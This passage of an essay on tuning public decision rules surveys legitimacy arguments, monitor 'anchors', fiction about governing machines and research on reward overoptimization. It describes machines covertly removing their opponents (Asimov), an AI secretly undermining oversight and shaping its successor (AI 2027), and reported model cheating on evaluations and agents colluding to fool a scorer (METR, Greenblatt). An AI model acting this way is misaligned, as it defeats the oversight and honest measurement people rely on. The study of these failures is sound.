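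Tuning the weights of a readable formula passes this test, but letting a tuner choose the form of the rule fails it when the result is unreadable, even if people chose the score and an official signs every decision. Danaher points out that an official may be ill-equipped to second-guess a system whose reasoning no human can interpret. A score that a technical team chose privately would also fail, since citizens had no part in choosing it.

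Danaher's argument still holds despite the reply about unstated weights, but it no longer supports unaided human judgement, because a committee that meets in private and gives no reasons is also opaque. His standard favours a readable, public formula over both the committee and the neural network.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only by leading to violations of duties that officials owe the public. For example, a woman who loses a benefit and cannot find out why cannot prepare an appeal, and the wrong lies in the lost appeal. This correction helps designers see what to protect. Volkov also thinks that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to these duties in the relevant way, and so doubts that the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them. That is harder to accept, because the agency that adopted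 the system still owes the woman an explanation, whatever the system itself owes her.

### When the number replaces the value

A clear public standard has its own drawback. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's long European holiday with two friends. The friends would not go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when their Fitbits showed that they had not met the day's target. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided to care so much about steps.

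Nguyen calls this *value capture*. A person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the simplified version takes over their reasoning. He gives citation rates, school rankings and grade averages as other examples. The crispness of such numbers gives them an advantage in both private thought and public justification. People lose self-government because they stop adjusting their values in the light of their own experience and, as Nguyen puts it, buy them "off the rack". In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he also applies the idea to values that are still developing, which an early number might prevent from ever becoming subtle.

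The argument does not rule out tuning. Nguyen exempts cases where people select a proxy, monitor it, and adapt it in light of their fuller values. A hospital can tune its weights to maximise years of life gained, as long as its staff can still recognise when that measure has gone wrong. But people can lose this ability even if they chose the score themselves. The hospital might adopt "years of life gained" after careful debate, report it annually, and promote the managers who raise it. Ten years later, nobody on its staff might think medicine has any other purpose. People would still choose the hospital's ends, but years of working to the score would have determined which ends they chose.

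The reply about unstated weights doesn't adequately address this, because a published weight's clarity makes it persuasive as well as easy to challenge. But the evidence for the argument is weak. The holiday story is an anecdote in which Nguyen has to guess at his characters' motives, and it doesn't show how often public bodies lose sight of their purposes in this way.

In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) builds on Nguyen and questions whether values are suitable targets for optimisation at all. This objection would restrict people as well as machines. Her best example is James Scott's history of scientific forestry in eighteenth-century Germany. Foresters who wanted more timber planted trees at regular intervals and cleared the undergrowth. Production rose, and their method became the world standard. Several generations later, the soil had deteriorated, disease and storms were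 doing more damage, and the forests had begun to die.

A score can be highest at a middle value, as −(x − 5)² is at x = 5, so she is mistaken that optimisation assumes more is always better. She contrasts this with a virtue such as courage, which has a right amount. Her better point is that the right amount depends on the situation and the people in it, so nobody could set it in advance. In the forestry example, the foresters could have included the soil in their score if they had understood its importance, but the damage took generations to appear. This supports changing one forest at a time and keeping some of the old ones, rather than a ban on optimising values.

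### Options on a par

Ruth Chang proposes that AI systems bring people in for hard choices, which no weighting can settle. In her view, a choice is hard when two options are *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

Suppose the committee knows everything relevant about patients A and B and still can't say that treating one would be better. If the two options were exactly equal, any improvement to one would make it the better choice, so the committee should prefer B if B's benefit rose from 0.90 to 0.91. Many people would feel that this improvement didn't settle the choice, and if they are right, the options weren't equal to begin with.

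The hospital's formula cannot represent this. At any given w, it ranks A above B, B above A, or the two as equal, and the tie at w = 6/11 disappears if B's benefit rises by 0.01. A tuner would still return a precise weight, but the precision would be false for patients like these.

Parity means that tuning a single weight doesn't reveal the right answer in hard cases, but easy cases are unaffected. For example, a patient with urgency 0.9 and benefit 0.8 ranks above one with 0.4 and 0.3 at every value of w. A designer could therefore give the formula a range of weights, say from 0.45 to 0.65, and let it rank two patients only when every weight in the range puts them in the same order. People would then decide between A and B, even after the small improvement in B's benefit, because that only moves the tipping point from 0.545 to 0.550, which is still within the range.

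On Chang's view, the people who receive such a case have to commit themselves to one option, and human values evolve through such commitments. A tuner cannot do this for them, because the data contain no hidden answer for it to find and its selection would not be anybody's commitment. Philosophers dispute whether parity exists. A sceptic would say that the committee is ignorant of some fact, or that "better" is vague. This dispute matters less to the question of who should decide than it might seem, because someone still has to make the choice and answer for it when the available evidence does not settle it.

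Committing case by case would bring back the contradictions of Monday and Tuesday, so the reply about unstated weights partly applies here too. But people can also commit to a general weight, as the transplant board arguably did when it raised the weight on placement efficiency. Chang might want people more closely involved than that, but the main part of her argument still holds, because it allows a published weight as long as the people who adopt it present it as their decision and not as a finding.

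### Human judgement as a structural requirement

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) defend human judgement on partly mathematical grounds in *The Ineliminable Anchor*. They ask whether a monitor can tell from a system's own records that the system is still pursuing its authorised goal. Suppose two runs leave identical records, but the system drifted from its goal in only one of them. A monitor that reads only the records must give both runs the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one. Adding more monitors that read the same records would not help. In the paper's example, bibliography entries for a real article and an invented one can look identical, and only a search of the literature can tell them apart. The monitor therefore needs information from outside the records, and Li and colleagues call the point where that information enters an *anchor*.

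The proof is sound, but it shows only that the monitor needs an outside reference. It does not show that a person has to provide it, since a program can search a library catalogue. Li and colleagues accept this and expect developers to automate routine checks. They also calculate how far apart checks can be. If each step is correct with probability at least p when the earlier steps were correct, then a run of L steps is entirely correct with probability at least p^L. For this guarantee to stay at 50% or more, the longest permissible run is

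L* = ⌊ln 0.5 / ln p⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. At p = 0.95 this gives 13 steps. At p = 0.99 it gives 68, and at p = 0.999 it gives 692. The need for checks therefore falls as systems become more reliable, so this part of the argument cannot establish a permanent role for people.

People's permanent role in setting goals follows from how Li and colleagues set up the problem. They consider only AI systems that serve human purposes, and they define the goal as whatever an authorised person or institution says it is, so people keep authority over it by definition. For contested goals such as research agendas and public policy, they sensibly recommend that AI analyse and advise while people keep the power to set and revise the goal. But a supporter of indirect normativity who would let a superintelligence revise human goals rejects this definition of the goal, and the mathematics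 gives them no reason to accept it. Li and colleagues leave society to judge whether the stipulated goal is legitimate.

They also acknowledge how poorly human checks can work, citing a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This weakens any case for human judgement that rests on accuracy. It has less effect on a case that rests on responsibility, which they illustrate with a good example. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, which the airline did not allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal rejected the argument. An institution that has to answer for its system's standards has a strong reason to keep control of them, at least while the law does not let a system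 answer for itself.

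## Machine-made rules in fiction

Novelists imagined machines that govern people long before any public body used a computer to tune a formula. Wiener wrote about mistaken purposes and Lewis about power over later generations, both in general terms. A story has to be more specific, because its author must decide who gave the machine its rule, what the machine did with it, and what people could still change. Stories are therefore useful for finding gaps in a plan, but they are not evidence that any outcome is likely, since an author can make any plan fail.

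In some of the stories below, a rule does harm because nobody can revise it, and in others because the machine revises it. Guarding against one danger can easily increase the other.

### Asimov's Machines

Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots three laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey people unless that would break the First Law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993), a study for computing professionals, treats the stories as thought experiments about this design.

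"The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), takes place in 2052. Four Machines, one for each region of Earth, plan the world economy. Unemployment, shortages and war have disappeared, and people follow the Machines' instructions because they benefit from doing so. But Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed small errors. World Steel has made 20,000 tons too much, the Mexican Canal is two months late, a Spanish mercury mine is producing too little, and a food plant in Tientsin has laid off workers.

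The Machines are not supposed to make errors, and if one does, nobody can look inside it to find out why. Mathematicians spent years designing a robot brain that could do the same kind of design calculations, then used it to design a more complicated one, and so on for ten steps. The research director says no human can check the result. When Byerley's staff showed a Machine its own answer about steel and asked it to account for the surplus, it replied, "The matter admits of no explanation."

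Byerley visits the officials in charge of the four regions and finds them untroubled. Ching, in Shanghai, admits that the Machine does all the work. Waste in his region has risen from about 0.001% of turnover to a little under 0.1%, which he blames on industry becoming larger and more complicated. Ngoma, in the Tropics, says his people could manage without the Machine, although they follow all its instructions. Szegeczowska, in Geneva, doesn't mind taking orders. Mackenzie, in Ottawa, knows more about robots than the others and calls the Machine a tool, because people still have to find new data and think of the right questions. He gives the example of cotton buyers, who grade a tuft by feel and can't explain what they are feeling for, so nobody can enter it as data. But choosing the questions gives people little control if they can't check the answers.

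Byerley suspects sabotage. Several of the people involved, including five directors of World Steel and the canal's engineer, belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He assumes they ignored the Machines' instructions, and he plans to ban the Society and remove its members from responsible posts, which would limit some civil liberties.

Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, tells him that he has it backwards. She argues first that disobedience cannot upset the Machines, because they learn to allow for it. If a Machine needs 100 tons of steel from a manager who always makes 10% less than it orders, it orders 111 tons. If he starts making 20% less, it orders 125. The manager believes he is using his own judgement, but as long as the Machine can predict him, his judgement does not affect how much steel it gets.

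Calvin's second argument is that, because the Machines work for everyone, the First Law has come to mean that they may not harm humanity. Economic chaos would harm humanity most, and the most likely cause of chaos would be the destruction of the Machines. She concludes that they are protecting themselves by easing their opponents out of influential jobs. The canal engineer had claimed that the Machine gave him a different answer the first time. If Calvin is right, the engineer was telling the truth, and the Machine let him cause a cave-in that ended his career on the project.

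Clarke instead reads the errors as a pretence that encourages people to think the Machines are fallible and still need humans. Calvin's explanation is less comforting, but it fits the plot better because particular people lose their positions as a result of the errors. She admits that it is a guess. Byerley's theory and hers explain the same facts, since a failed member of the Society may have disobeyed the Machine or may have been its target. If Calvin's theory is true, any bad result could be part of a plan, so people could no longer use failures to tell whether the Machines were working properly.

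Calvin predicts that Byerley's ban would keep running into trouble. She says the Machines might also decide that people would be better off in farming villages or a caste system, and would lead them there without telling them, because knowing would make them unhappy. The Machines would then be choosing the ends as well as the means. Byerley is horrified. Calvin replies that this may be wonderful, because it puts an end to war, and that humanity was always at the mercy of economic forces and the weather. Her answer is poor because the Machines, unlike the weather, ruin the careers of people who object to them.

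Asimov gives Calvin the last word, but readers can still side with Byerley. Calvin believes that Byerley, the official who worries most about the Machines, is himself a robot, so he may be subject to the same laws as they are.

A later Asimov story, "The Machine That Won the War" (1961), reverses the situation. Everyone credits a giant computer with winning a war, but the officials confess to one another that they doctored its data and calculations because they did not trust either. The director admits that he hardly used its answers. People had kept control of every decision, but nobody could hold them to account because they let everyone believe the machine was deciding.

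### The Zeroth Law

In Asimov's novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), two robots, Daneel and Giskard, work out the wider law for themselves. They get the idea from a loophole in the word "human". Fandom's plot summary describes how a robot overseer on the planet Solaria attacks a visiting ship's captain because it does not recognise him as human. It accepts that his companion is human, but this does not override its instructions to destroy intruders. If someone changes what a rule's words cover, the rule can therefore protect far fewer people even though its wording stays the same.

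Clarke identifies the turning point as the moment when the robots realise that if people can alter the laws through definitions, perhaps robots can too. The thought is so contrary to their design that one seizes up mid-sentence. Later, facing an urgent threat to humanity, a robot concludes that a law above the First forbids robots to injure humanity or let it come to harm. The three original laws give way to this "Zeroth Law".

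A human roboticist objects that humanity is an abstraction, since you can see an injury to a person but not to humanity. The robot answers that one might detect the hum of everyone's mental activity at once. That would show that humanity exists, but not what is good for it. One of the robots raises a more practical difficulty. The First Law deals with individuals and certainties, while the Zeroth deals with groups and probabilities.

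A small calculation shows how much this matters. (It is this author's, not Asimov's.) Suppose a robot simply counts lives. It may then kill n people for a chance p of saving N others whenever

p × N > n.

If a robot weighs a thousand certain deaths against the chance of saving ten billion people, that chance only has to exceed one in ten million to justify the deaths. Nobody can predict the course of history that accurately, so a robot that reasons this way could justify almost anything. Asimov's First Law, taken literally, is a hard constraint that rules out this reasoning, whereas the Zeroth Law allows harm to individuals to be weighed against the benefit to humanity.

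Asimov's earlier robots had already begun to move in this direction. Clarke quotes several stories in which a robot may harm one person to save more, and robots decide by the number of people because judging their talents or usefulness would take too long. Saving time is a sensible reason to use a simple score, but the robots and their designers chose that score, rather than the people the robots might harm.

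At the end of the novel, an enemy of Earth plans to make the planet's crust radioactive. Giskard, who can read and adjust minds, prevents the quick version of the plan, which would kill everyone there. He allows a slow version because it will push people to leave and settle other worlds. He cannot be sure that this will help humanity, and the conflict with the First Law destroys his brain. His makers had built the First Law into his circuits, whereas the Zeroth Law was only a conclusion he had reached. The First Law still did not stop him from acting, so it failed to protect the people of Earth, and no robot had asked them whether they wanted to leave.

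Asimov treats Giskard with sympathy, and the plan to spread humanity across the galaxy works. But in Clarke's account of the later novels, robots treat people paternally, manipulate their minds, and conclude that they must shape humanity as well as protect it. People become placid and stop developing. Clarke points out that Asimov's robots, unlike those in earlier fiction, could take over without force.

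### Rules that nobody can revise

The obvious remedy is to fix the rule so firmly that no machine can reinterpret it. Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands ..." (1947) is about such a rule. An inventor, Sledge, has built humanoid robots whose directive is to serve people, obey them and guard them from harm. He made the directive impossible for anyone to change so that nobody could misuse the robots. They spread from planet to planet and offer their services free.

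The humanoids never depart from their instructions. They forbid driving, sharp tools, strong drink and most sports because these are dangerous. They also treat unhappiness as a harm and cure it with drugs or brain surgery. They eventually operate on Sledge, who wakes contented and no longer believes that he invented them. Underhill, the main character, is left sitting with his hands folded because there is nothing else he may do. Williamson wrote the story soon after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and later explained that he had been worrying about well-meant inventions with disastrous results.

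The trouble with the directive comes from its priority over everything else. It contains no obvious mistake, and most people would probably vote for it because they want protection from harm. But if avoiding harm always comes first, a one-in-a-million risk of injury outweighs any amount of freedom or pleasure, and a perfectly reliable machine will act on that. In a weighted score, freedom could sometimes outweigh that risk. Hard constraints stop a tuner from trading away something important, but a badly drawn one can override everything else.

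*The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, a 1994 paper inspired by Asimov, asks how software agents should define harm, how they should resolve conflicts between avoiding harm and their other goals, and when they should stop a person from harming herself. The humanoids always intervene. A better rule would depend on the person and the risk, and people would need to be able to correct it when it was wrong.

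Clarke draws the same lesson from Asimov. People need a way to change any values they give machines, because human values change. A justice system built around punishment may give way to one built around redemption, and a later society might be left with robots that still enforce the standards of the late twentieth century. He expects changing a machine's values to be hard, because most of them are implicit and spread through its whole design, so there is no single part to replace.

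Yet Sledge had a reason for locking the directive. People can also revise a rule badly, as they do in another of the Asimov stories that Clarke discusses. Some robots kept rescuing workers whose jobs briefly exposed them to radiation, though it did them little harm. Officials therefore obtained robots without the second half of the First Law. These robots could not injure anyone, but they had no duty to prevent an injury. The change looked small and practical. But such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a person, because it knew it could catch the weight in time and so dropping it did not count as an injury. It could then decide not to catch the weight, because it had no duty to.

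So people need to be able to correct a rule without the machine being able to change it, and someone needs to check the corrections. None of these stories has an institution that ensures this. Sledge relied on a lock, the officials on their own good sense, and Asimov's roboticists on fixed wording that their robots then reinterpreted.

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined a different kind of fixed rule in *Observation on the Spot* (1982). His traveller Ijon Tichy visits a planet where one country has filled its surroundings with tiny machines that make it physically impossible to hurt another person. Lem calls this the "ethicsphere". Unlike a legal ban on assault, which leaves the choice to the individual and punishes the offender afterwards, the ethicsphere stops the blow from landing.

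The ethicsphere's rule is much narrower than the humanoids' directive, because people may still take risks with their own lives, and many victims of violence would think the protection worth its drawbacks. Lem is less sure. Machines already do all the necessary work in this country, so people have little to do, and now they can't take credit for being peaceful either. Some resent the protection and look for ways round it. Lem's doubt is hard to weigh against the suffering that the ethicsphere prevents, but he recognises that people may want to choose to behave well, a value that a count of injuries would miss.

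### Handing over authority

Asimov's regional officials lost power without deciding to give it up, by accepting good advice for years until they could no longer refuse it. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the United States of North America formally hands control of its nuclear weapons to Colossus, a computer it has built inside the Rocky Mountains. The President is glad to be rid of the burden, but Charles Forbin, who directed the project, has doubts. The builders have sealed Colossus off so that nobody can interfere with it. This makes sense as deterrence, because an enemy who thinks the defenders might hesitate may be tempted to attack.

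Colossus soon discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, and the two demand to be linked. When the governments later cut the link, the computers use their missiles to force them to restore it. Colossus then takes control of the world by the same means. Its makers wanted a machine that would prevent war, and it can claim to be doing that. They had protected it from sabotage and human weakness, but the same protection kept Forbin from correcting it.

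Jones clearly regards Colossus's rule as a disaster, but his version has one advantage over Asimov's: the President could have refused on a particular day. "The Evitable Conflict" has no such day. Ching and Ngoma each had plausible reasons for following the next instruction, and by doing so they together gave the Machines as much authority as Colossus took by force.

In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a book of essays on the distant future of technology, Stanisław Lem considers a society that hands its own regulation to a machine too complex for anyone to follow, and he discusses the dangers of such "electrocracy". Even a regulator that is not hostile, if told to keep society stable, may do so by means people would never have approved, and they will see only the results. To take an example that is not Lem's, a regulator told to reduce unemployment could create jobs or discourage people from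 having children. After twenty years the two policies might produce the same figures, and someone who checked only the figures would have no reason to object to either.

Lem wrote this as an argument, without characters or a plot, which makes it stronger. Asimov has to make Calvin extraordinarily perceptive for anyone to find out what the Machines are doing. Lem's society might have no one like her, and its regulator could run for generations without anyone learning how it works.

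### Machines that shape their successors

The idea that machines might develop in a direction nobody chose is older than computers. In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller finds a country that has destroyed most of its machinery. A scholar there had argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals and would one day dominate people. The scholar reasoned that machines could evolve without reproducing or wanting anything, because owners kept and improved the ones that served them best and scrapped the others. Useful machines therefore multiplied, and people came to depend on them more with every improvement.

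The Erewhonians responded by destroying every invention from the previous 271 years, a limit they agreed on after years of arguing about a type of laundry mangle. Butler treats both Darwin's ideas and his own characters' reasoning playfully, and he has another Erewhonian reply that machines are merely extra limbs. Still, the scholar's argument describes a real feature of evolutionary search, which is that each choice to keep the better machine can be sensible and the choices can still add up to an outcome no one wanted. A country that notices this late may have to give up useful machines too.

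People do the selecting in Butler's fiction, but an AI system takes over that job in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Eli Lifland and several co-authors published in 2025. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems for AI research, including research on how to control later systems. As the systems improve, a shrinking group of human managers loses touch with the work. One of the systems, Agent-4, has developed goals that its makers did not intend. It quietly undermines the company's oversight while preparing to shape its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than follow the company's written principles, as OpenBrain intends.

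Asimov's robots behave differently. Daneel and Giskard sincerely accept the law they reinterpret and worry about whether they have understood it, whereas Agent-4 knows what its makers want and works around it. The two cases call for different safeguards, because people might have argued Giskard out of his plan, but arguing with Agent-4 would only teach it what to hide.

Clarke suggested a Procreation Law, under which no robot may help to design or make another unless the new robot's actions are subject to the laws. Asimov's Machines could have satisfied it, because they still had the First Law after ten rounds of design, but they interpreted the First Law in a way that nobody had approved. Agent-4 would break the Procreation Law and hide that it had done so. In both cases, someone other than the designing machine would have to test what the new one does, and OpenBrain has come to rely on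 its AI systems for much of that testing.

Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the writers forced themselves to pick specific goals for Agent-4, although such goals are very hard to predict. They chose aims that help with almost any purpose, such as gaining resources, and had the AIs pursue them for their own sake. He recalls giving this a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Adding details makes it easier to see how one system could corrupt the next, but it also makes the whole story less likely. If a story contains twenty details and each is 90% likely given the ones before, the chance that all of them come true is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

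AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the plot by replacing OpenBrain's clear lead with a race in which two rivals are only a month behind. It makes this change because the real industry looked more crowded by the start of 2026. Several companies' AI systems then compete for control, so there is no longer a single answer to who shapes the next system.

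The original scenario has two endings, which diverge after researchers find signs that Agent-4's goals are not the ones they intended. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using Agent-4 for fear of losing its lead. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve its own aims, and people never regain control. In the "slowdown" ending, the company shuts Agent-4 down. The company has this choice because the warning comes early enough and it still has a working off switch. When Calvin told Byerley what she thought the Machines were doing, it was too late for him to make such a choice, and he had no working off switch.

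## Whether a tuned rule still serves what its authors meant

Williamson's humanoids carried out their directive perfectly, and the people they served lost nearly everything it didn't cover. A tuned rule can go wrong in the same way on a smaller scale. Its authors choose a score because it tends to correlate with what they want, and at first a better score usually brings a better result. They may then keep the same score while the tuner optimises for it more and more aggressively.

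### What happens to the things a score leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied this mathematically for incomplete scores. In their model, people care about L features of the world and want more of each, but the score covers only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The features can't all rise together because they draw on the same money, time or attention. The system changes the world gradually until the score is as high as it can go.

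Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the score counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the site begins with plenty of diversity and well-being and little of the other two:

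| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the tuner does what its designers hoped. Then the score rises another 4 points while total value falls by 6, and the site ends up worse than it was before tuning.

The loss in this example stops when diversity and well-being reach zero. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem shows that, under two conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete score eventually pushes total value below any given level. The first condition is, loosely, that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. This holds, for instance, when each extra unit of a feature adds less and less value for the resources it uses. The second is that at least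 one omitted feature can fall a very long way. If even the worst possible level of every omitted feature is tolerable, the loss is limited.

The theorem also assumes that the system never stops and can reach any state the resources allow. Many tuners can reach fewer states. The lung algorithm could produce only the outcomes that some setting of its six weights allowed, so a poor score could harm some patients but could not reduce an omitted good without limit. A tuner that is allowed to rewrite the whole formula comes closer to the theorem's assumptions.

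Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found two ways to avoid this result. First, if the system keeps every omitted feature at its starting level, any gain in the score is a real gain, but designers would have to protect things they haven't listed. Second, people can replace the score at regular intervals. This does not help if the system might wreck an omitted feature for a tiny gain before anyone reacts, and the only safe choice then is to switch it off immediately. But if the system never wastes resources, people can direct it to the features that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. Each step is then an improvement, as long as the system changes the world slowly compared with how often people step in and leaves them free to do so.

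A score can also include something it shouldn't. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a small reward for a stepping stone to the goal can ruin an agent's behaviour. Suppose the goal is worth M points, but an agent can reach it only once every hundred steps, for an average of M/100 per step. If the designers also give M/20 for each step spent at the stepping stone, the agent scores five times as much by staying there for good.

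In Singh and colleagues' experiment, the extra reward for opening boxes avoided this problem because the search scored every candidate reward by how much food the agents ate.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the Goodhart effect in language models at OpenAI. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and then tune a language model to score highly on it. Checking whether the answers are really improving would mean asking people repeatedly, which is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked how the gold score changed.

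They optimised in two ways. *Best-of-n* selection generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured how far the probabilities of different answers had moved from the original model, using a quantity called KL divergence. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, where ln is the natural logarithm. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score R, measured from the original model's average:

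- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how fast the answers improve at first, and β reflects how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.2 in the best-of-n curve, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5, where the answers are no better than the original model's.

Best-of-n needs about 1,400 candidates to reach d = 2.5 but about 200 billion to reach d = 5, so with these illustrative coefficients nobody would ever lose the whole gain that way. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each step starts from the model the previous step produced, and d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

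Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did barely better than chance.

Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the model keeps giving them higher scores after extra words have stopped helping. Ordinary noise cannot explain the fall. Suppose the score equals true value plus a random error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Picking high scores then partly means picking answers whose errors happen to be positive, so true value rises only half as much as the score on average, but it still rises.

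El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome of optimising an imperfect measure depends on how common very large errors are. If a hospital's score slightly misjudges everyone's remaining years, it will choose patients who are slightly worse candidates for treatment. A few typing errors that credit patients with 900 years to gain are much worse, because a rule that looks for the largest gains will treat those patients first. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak version of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong version, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the errors are independent of the true value. When extreme values of both are rare, this did not change the kind of effect. When extreme errors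 are common, they found a case where over-optimisation still occurs.

The gold model limits what the 2022 experiment can establish. Gao and colleagues point out that it leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what they want. They also did not expect that their models could manipulate the scorer on purpose, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

### What later experiments changed

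Later papers have found the same basic pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows the same rise and fall in best-of-n selection.

However, selecting by an imperfect score does not always lower quality. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which a decline in quality is inevitable. Wahi reports that the same paper also describes cases where quality rises throughout, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers.

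Wahi also reports a case in which an automatic search revised the written prompt of a system that looked for defects and explained its findings to an AI judge. One revision raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge was more likely to pass. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change. This is a single case from Wahi's own earlier work, but it weakens the argument that people can check a tuned text by reading it. A reviewer could easily approve an instruction to use standard terms without realising that it improved only the pass rate.

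Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how hard a tuner should push, given how many human comparisons its score rests on. In their theory, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K passes about ln M, further optimisation has nothing left to gain and risks making things worse. To test the part about data, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score followed √(ln M) closely. That term grows by only about 40% over the whole range, although the data grow 500-fold, so it soon becomes expensive to improve a score by collecting more opinions. For the smallest reward model, plain ln M fitted almost equally well (0.990 against 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect),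 so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a gold model instead of people.

How developers choose a scorer is a greater worry. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained AI judges of creative writing, some of which reasoned before giving a verdict while others answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. But when the judges were used to train other models to write, the non-reasoning ones produced better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one run with a reasoning judge, the writer's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501, below the final rating of 542 for a writer trained just as long by an off-the-shelf judge.

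A judge can pass a test on old examples and still be a poor guide once a system starts producing new examples to score well with it. It is less clear that quick judges are better, because the gold model was itself a quick judge and may share their preferences, and because the researchers trained the two kinds of judge differently. A limited follow-up with a different gold model was inconclusive.

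### Systems that go after the score

In most of these experiments, the tuner keeps whatever scores well, so the system drifts toward behaviour whose faults the scorer misses. Current AI agents can also look for ways to cheat during a task. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

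METR's estimate of GPT-5.6's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated the model's cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised it to over 270 hours. Discarding them removed the data for several of the longest tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World, which also reports that METR considered none of the three figures robust. Greenblatt's (2026) *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that in July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test worked together for days to trick its scorer into accepting cheats.

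This creates a problem for anyone who tunes a rule by how well agents perform under it. If one of two constitutions makes agents more willing to cheat, a tuner that misses the cheating could rate that constitution far above the other. METR's staff looked for cheating and had access to the model's reasoning, but they still could not agree on a single number, whereas automatic scoring would have produced one anyway.

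### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to stop early. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, a tuner that stops at 25 candidates instead of 1,400 still gets 84% of the best possible gain. Caution is cheap when the curve has this shape. Unfortunately, only the gold score reveals the shape, and in real use there is no gold score. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the original model, but in Gao and colleagues' tests this worked just like stopping early and gave no better trade-off. (They caution that the result may depend on their settings.)

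A tuner can also optimise less hard by choosing candidates at random, with higher scores making a candidate more likely to be picked, instead of always taking the top one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, choosing among 75 candidates. No single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every kind of scoring error. The paper calls the method a modest mitigation.

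*From Curiosity to Caution* reports that lowering the score of unfamiliar-looking answers improved results, which kept getting better as the number of candidates grew. But good new ideas can look unfamiliar too, so the penalty can also exclude them. The evolved constitution under which agents hardly ever spoke would have looked very odd beside the human-written ones, and a strong penalty might have removed it. People who use search to find rules nobody had thought of would then miss some of them.

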